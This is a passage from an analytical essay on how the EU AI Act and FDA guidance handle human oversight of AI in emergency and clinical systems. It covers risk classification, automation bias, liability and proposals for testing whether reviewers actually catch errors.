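Article 14 does not generally require overseers to look for evidence from outside the system. It comes closest to doing so for remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example from camera footage. A deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. EU or national law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities where the requirement is considered disproportionate. Two people who compare the same pair of images still add less evidence than one who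 checks the person's identity documents.

The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists deployers' duties. The main one is to assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support". Deployers must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system, suspend it if they have reason to think it presents a risk, and report serious incidents immediately.

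The words "authority" and "support" address real failures. Staff at some of the Italian firms feared blame for challenging the AI, and clinicians responded to sepsis alerts more slowly on days when there were many. But neither article sets a minimum time per alert or a maximum number of alerts per person, so a hospital could give a well-trained nurse full power to overrule the system but no time to do it.

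Deployers must also keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. Logs help evaluate a human check only if they record what the person concluded. The Johns Hopkins sepsis system prompted users to record a verdict, whereas the system in the Saudi trial recorded only an acknowledgement.

### Which crisis systems the Act covers

Annex III of the Act lists uses that make an AI system high-risk, including evaluating emergency calls, dispatching police, firefighters or medical crews, deciding who gets them first, and triaging emergency patients. According to *How the AI Act Will Shape the Future of Emergency Services*, an article from the European Emergency Number Association, the Act allows these systems under certain conditions. AI that is a medical device also counts as high-risk if product law requires an outside body to assess it.

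The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) give the example of a tool that transcribes a call live, compares it with past calls and checks for signs of a life-threatening emergency. This matches the Copenhagen software almost exactly. The table applies the Act and the draft guidelines to the earlier cases as if each system were in use in the EU.

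| System | High-risk? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Cardiac arrest alerts | Yes | Evaluates emergency calls |
| Software that ranks patients for the first free ambulance | Yes | Sets priority in dispatch |
| Sepsis alerts | Probably | Likely to be a medical device |
| Earthquake warnings | Probably not | Monitors seismic activity without dispatching emergency services |
| Outbreak signals from news reports | Probably not | Monitors public information without dispatching emergency services |
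| Chatbot threat detection | Not as law enforcement | The company acts on its own behalf |
| Models of banking crises | Probably not | Assesses countries or banks, not people |
| Missile warnings and military intelligence | No | Article 2 excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes |

The EU AI Act's military exclusion leaves out some of the cases with the highest stakes. The Act covers a commercial chatbot in civilian use, but it would not apply to an analyst who used a military copy to write an intelligence report. Governments would have to make their own rules on labelling such reports.

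The Act also applies only to software that infers how to produce its output, so it probably doesn't cover the fixed-rule alert in the Saudi trial or the Basel Committee's credit formula, although a false alert from a simple rule can mislead people just as easily.

Earthquake warning systems could be classed as high-risk because of the machines connected to them. Annex III separately covers safety components in the supply of gas, which might include an automatic shut-off valve.

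Annex III lists several police uses of AI as high-risk, including some systems that assess a person's risk of offending, but only when the police or someone acting on their behalf uses them. Under the European Commission's draft, a private company acts on behalf of the police if they have delegated the task to it or asked for its help in a specific case, but not if it acts voluntarily or to comply with a legal obligation. The draft gives the example of an accounting firm that uses AI to look for money laundering because the law requires it to. OpenAI's scanning of conversations, an issue in the Tumbler Ridge case, would therefore stay outside this category even if a new law made the company report dangerous users. However, a chatbot that triages people who contact an emergency mental health service is high-risk, because a mistake could send help to the wrong person.

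General-purpose models could fall under the Act by another route. If a provider presents its model as useful for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat the model as high-risk. Excluding those uses in the terms of service is not enough if the company's advertising promotes them. This could affect companies whose chatbots doctors use for emergency triage.

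Some of the draft's distinctions are weak. It excludes from the emergency category a tool that transcribes poor-quality calls and picks out keywords, because the tool does not evaluate the call. It also describes how the tool saves call-takers the time of asking callers to repeat themselves, but asking again was the best check Copenhagen's dispatchers had. If the tool wrote "breathing" where the caller had said "not breathing", the transcript could mislead a dispatcher as badly as a missing alert.

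### Why adding a reviewer does not lower the risk class

Article 6(3) lets a provider claim an exemption for a system on the Annex III list if the system performs only a minor task. The task can be narrow procedural work, improving something a person has already finished, detecting patterns in past decisions, or preparing an assessment that someone else will make. Systems that profile people do not qualify.

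Adding a person to the process does not qualify a system for the exemption. Under the European Commission's draft, human involvement "has no effect on the classification" because it does not change the system's purpose. How people use the output can only help to show that the system's task is minor. A tool that gives an official the relevant legal provisions may count as preparation, but a tool that recommends a decision on the case does not, even if the official makes the final decision. Similarly, a system that predicts wildfires and recommends where to send crews is high-risk, while one that supplies risk data for analysts and a commander to evaluate is exempt.

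Under the draft, a reviewer does not take a system out of the high-risk class, even if the reviewer has full power to overturn the output. *Doctrine as a Fixed Point* (Bauer, 2026) summarises the rule less strictly, as covering reviewers who cannot overturn the output. The stricter rule makes sense, because the power to overturn an output doesn't help a reviewer who doesn't notice that it is wrong.

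This removes the incentive to add a token reviewer to avoid regulation. But a provider whose human check demonstrably catches errors gets no better classification than one whose reviewers approve everything.

The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. According to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act High-Risk Classification 2026*, the European Commission extended its consultation on the draft to 23 July 2026 and planned to adopt the final version by the end of the year. The Commission does not seem to have published a final version by early December.

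### The delay to 2027 and 2028

The duties for systems on the Annex III list were due to start on 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law in force since 27 July 2026, moved that date to 2 December 2027, and the date for medical devices and other regulated products to 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) gives two reasons for the delay: the technical standards that companies would follow were late, and so were the national authorities that would enforce the rules. The new dates will not move automatically if the standards are still missing. The duties have not changed, according to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*.

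The Act will apply to systems already in use only if their design changes significantly after the relevant date, but providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. Copenhagen's ambulance service adopted its cardiac arrest software years ago. Unless the software's design changes significantly, the service may not have to meet the oversight rules until 2030, about a decade after the trial in which the alerts helped dispatchers little.

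### The FDA's test of independent review

In 2016 the US Congress removed some software for clinicians from the legal definition of a medical device. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which the agency reissued on 29 January with a minor correction, explains how it interprets that law. Software is exempt only if it meets all four of these criteria:

1. It does not analyse medical images, signals from laboratory instruments, or patterns such as a heart tracing.
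2. It works with medical information about a patient, such as a diagnosis or a single blood result, or with sources such as clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a health professional's decision without replacing or directing their judgement.
4. It enables the professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

The FDA recommends that makers meet the criterion on independent review by explaining in plain language what the software is for, which data it uses, how the developers built it and how well it did in testing. For each patient, the software should also show the relevant facts and point out anything missing or unexpected. Pointing out missing data would help with a system like Epic's sepsis model, which cannot score patients reliably until a blood count is available.

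In one FDA example, software suggests follow-up options after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics. The doctor has plenty of time, but the maker does not disclose which parts of the patient's record the software reads, how the cases were spread across clinics and types of patient, or which variables most influenced the suggestion. The FDA considers the software a device because a doctor could not tell whether the advice suited the patient.

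The FDA also does not consider software for a "critical, time-sensitive task or decision" to meet the criterion, however much the maker discloses, because the clinician probably won't have time to review the basis of the recommendation. The agency adds that this lack of time increases automation bias in urgent situations.

Two pairs of examples show how time affects whether software is regulated. Software that predicts a patient's future risk of heart trouble from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test may go unregulated, but the same software is regulated as a device if it predicts the risk over the next 24 hours. Software that recommends a care pathway for chronic back pain may also go unregulated, but software that does so for back pain after an accident is regulated.

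FDA guidance treats software as a medical device if it analyses a patient's information to detect a life-threatening condition, such as stroke or sepsis, and then raises an alarm. By that reading, the sepsis alerts in US hospitals are devices, although the guidance is only the agency's current view and is not legally binding.

The 2026 revision changed the FDA's reasoning about urgency more than the result. The law firm Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the FDA used to treat urgency as a reason why software failed the criterion on supporting a professional's decision, and now treats it as an obstacle to independent review. The new reasoning is clearer, because the problem with an urgent alert is that nobody has time to check it.

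Covington also notes that the FDA still has not defined "time-critical". The agency applies the term to software that predicts whether a heart failure patient will need to go into hospital, which may be days away, but it is willing to leave unregulated a tool that estimates the chance of dying within 90 days of a lung transplant. Makers of software that falls between these examples have to guess whether the term applies to it. The time available can also vary between hospitals. Epic's sepsis model, for example, gave much more warning in Oregon than at Emory.

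| | EU AI Act | FDA guidance |
|---|---|---|
| Main question | Is the system's intended use on the list? | Could a clinician review the basis of the recommendation? |
| Effect of a human reviewer | Does not by itself lower the risk class | Can exempt the software from device rules |
| Effect of urgency | None on the risk class, and oversight is still mandatory | The software counts as a device |

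The FDA has a more realistic view of urgent decisions than the EU. If nobody can check an output in time, the software has to be reliable, and regulating it as a device lets the agency examine it before hospitals buy it. The EU also imposes requirements on the software, but it expects effective human oversight even when a dispatcher may have only a few seconds to respond.

The FDA's approach is weaker for non-urgent decisions, because it exempts software on the assumption that clinicians will use their time well. Reviewing the basis of a recommendation is also a weaker check than verifying the recommendation, as CORA's misleading citations showed.

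### Whether people can do what the rules require

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, is a prominent critic of oversight rules. In a 2022 article quoted in *AI and Human Oversight*, he argues that people "are unable to perform the desired oversight functions", and that rules requiring oversight therefore legitimise faulty and controversial algorithms without fixing them. An agency can answer complaints about its software by pointing out that a person makes the final decision.

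Green wants institutions to take over the main responsibility from individual overseers. Before using an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and give evidence that any human check works. The public could then review the case and reject it.

The experiments with doctors support Green's doubts about people who review an output using only the information the system had. The evidence is less discouraging when the checker can gather new information. Clinicians at the Johns Hopkins hospitals, who could examine the patient, judged sepsis alerts far better than chance. Human checks can work under some conditions, but requiring a check does not create those conditions.

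Green's argument that human oversight can legitimise bad systems applies less to the AI Act than to many older policies. Human oversight is one of several requirements for high-risk systems, and under Article 14 its particular purpose is to deal with risks that remain after the others are met, so a provider cannot use a reviewer to excuse an inaccurate system. The argument applies better to the FDA's exemption, under which some software avoids the agency's review because a clinician could check it.

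Article 14 requires staff to be able to oversee an AI system, but Bauer, a compliance consultant, points out that an inspector can see only procedures, such as a list of trained staff. That ability also declines fastest when the system is good, because staff rarely need to use it. Bauer cites a study in which 40 clinicians, all of whom might have looked like competent overseers on paper, diagnosed torn knee ligaments from scans. Automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI assistance.

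Bauer's proposed remedy is a financial pledge. A provider that claims to have capable people behind its AI would promise to pay the client a fixed sum if they failed. Let *v* be the client's loss and *θ* the chance that the client can prove the failure. For the average payment to cover the loss, the pledge must be at least:

*v* / *θ*

If a failure costs €100,000 and the client can prove it half the time, the pledge must be at least €200,000. If the checkers rely on a tool built on the same AI model as the system, the tool may make the same mistakes, so they would detect fewer failures. If the chance of proof fell to 30%, the minimum pledge would rise to about €333,000.

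The pledge is convincing only if the provider could afford to pay it and a court would enforce it. Courts often refuse to enforce sums far above the actual loss. By Bauer's calculations, courts in the United States and Austria would limit payment to compensation, while English courts might allow a higher multiple. The remedy also depends on a contract, so it might suit a company that buys expert reports, but a patient whose cardiac arrest a dispatcher missed has no contract with the software's maker.

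An ambulance service could test the capability more directly by playing its dispatchers recorded calls with known outcomes, mixing in some wrong alerts, and counting how many of those they caught. Repeating the test each year would show whether the skill was fading. Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 specifically requires such tests.

### The moral crumple zone

Oversight rules can also harm the person doing the oversight. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, the human operator nearest to an automated system absorbs the blame for its failure, which protects the technology and the companies behind it.

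The Uber test driver, whose car gave almost no warning before the crash, is a clear example of a scapegoat, and Petrov's reprimand looks similar. *AI and Human Oversight* cites a warning that both patients and clinicians could become scapegoats for errors that come from an AI system's opaque behaviour.

Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to give human overseers authority and support. A court or regulator could use this duty to ask how many alerts the dispatcher was handling and whether the service ever punished people for ignoring alerts. If investigators look only at the last decision, however, the duty to name an overseer makes it easier to find someone to blame.

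Liability law may shift some of the blame back to manufacturers. EU countries have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised Product Liability Directive, which Bauer describes. The directive requires disclosure of evidence. It also lets a court presume that a product was defective or caused the harm if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, unless the company shows otherwise. The European Commission withdrew a separate directive on AI liability in February 2025, and nothing has replaced it.

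### Oversight that depends on risk

One reply to Green is to require close human control only where it is worth the effort. *AI and Human Oversight* proposes that an organisation describe how it will use a system, assess the risk and then choose the type of oversight. Medium-risk and high-risk uses need a person in the loop, while low-risk uses need only a person on the loop. In sensitive fields such as public policy and defence, people also keep ultimate authority over the system's objectives. Matching control to risk saves reviewers' time for the cases that matter most, which reduces alert fatigue.

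Risk alone is a poor guide to how much human checking an emergency needs, though. *AI and Human Oversight* recommends oversight in proportion to the risk, but acknowledges that review can slow down urgent decisions. An earthquake warning protects lives, so the paper's framework would seem to put a person in the loop, although there is no time for one. The framework would work better for crises if it also considered the time available for checking and the harm a false alarm does. Article 14 leaves more room for this because it takes account of context as well as risk.

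### Conditions for effective oversight

Another reply is to spell out what effective oversight needs. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) do this in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, which grew out of a 2025 seminar of specialists in computing, psychology, law and philosophy. They agree with Green that oversight fails easily and may sometimes be impossible, and they warn that bad arrangements create an "illusion of human control", in which people are responsible for preventing harm but have no means to do it.

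Gaube and colleagues define oversight as a deliberate activity, so an organisation has to assign people to it and train them. The overseer must be able to recognise a problem and act on it. They judge success by whether harm becomes less likely or less severe, which is a better test than whether someone signed a form.

They also distinguish three goals of increasing difficulty. In a *handover*, a person takes control when the system fails or reaches its limits. In *error detection*, the person spots and overrides wrong outputs. In *synergy*, the person and the system together do better than either alone, which Vaccaro and colleagues found to be uncommon when the AI was the better of the two. An organisation that names its goal can choose a suitable test. A service that only needs a handover can run drills with the system switched off, but one that relies on error detection has to measure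 how many errors its staff catch.

The most useful part of the framework for crisis diagnosis is its division of oversight into layers:

- In *real-time oversight*, someone checks individual outputs, as a radiologist does when correcting an AI-written report.
- In *systemic oversight*, developers or managers look at many cases together and retrain the system, or change the way people use it.
- In *compliance oversight*, someone enforces the law and the contract, for instance by ordering a hospital to have its model retrained.

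Someone who reviews a year of calls can learn how often cardiac arrest alerts are right, which a dispatcher cannot know from ignoring one alert. The reviewer could then raise the alert threshold or change the message from an instruction to a prompt to ask again about breathing. The systemic layer also gives people control over systems that leave no time for a check, such as ShakeAlert.

Green's institutional oversight has much in common with the two slower layers, but Green would make an agency produce its evidence and win public approval before using an algorithm. Gaube and colleagues offer a definition, a template for documenting oversight and a list of open research questions, but they do not test whether organisations that follow the template prevent more harm. Testing this would require a comparison with the same system running without the overseer, which few organisations have.

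### A queue but no rejections

A simpler rule comes from humanitarian aid. *AllotNet* (Nowak, 2026) presents software that ranks households by who should get help first when there is too little for everyone, then builds a list for a person to review. The question is urgent because aid from the main donor countries fell by 23.1% in 2025. Nowak's laboratory has a rule that the software may queue cases for people to review but "may not reject anyone on its own."

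This is one laboratory's rule, and aid agencies in general have not adopted it. The software has learned only from simulated people so far, so no one has tested how reviewers would use it. Annex III covers systems that decide who is eligible for essential public assistance, but only if a public authority or someone acting on its behalf uses them. The Act would not normally cover an independent charity that ranked its own applicants. Nowak follows the Act's requirements anyway and, citing Green, does not treat human oversight as a guarantee.

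The rule reflects an imbalance that also exists in crisis diagnosis. A reviewer can catch a case that software wrongly adds to the queue, but never sees one that it wrongly removes. Copenhagen's alerts already worked this way, since they could raise a suspicion but not cancel the dispatcher's own. A filter that hid unusual outbreak reports from analysts would break the rule.

When resources are short, however, a place at the bottom of the queue may amount to rejection. Nowak cites a programme in Togo that used mobile phone data to find the poorest 29% of people in rural areas. The software found 47% of those who qualified, and 47% of the people it selected did qualify. In a group of 1,000 households, 290 would qualify, but the top 290 places would include only 136 of them. Reviewers could remove the 154 households that did not qualify, but the 154 that should have replaced them would be scattered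 among the other 710. The government's alternative, choosing by area, would have missed even more, between 55% and 67% of those who qualified.

Reviewers could estimate the size of this problem by checking a random sample of low-ranked cases. In the Togo example, a random 100 of the bottom 710 households would include about 22 that qualified. An ambulance service or hospital could do the same with calls and patients its software did not flag, but it would need a far larger sample because real cases are much rarer in emergencies. In Copenhagen, the software missed 15% of about 1,110 cardiac arrests in 169,049 calls, so a reviewer would have to listen to roughly 1,000 unflagged calls, on average, to find one missed arrest.
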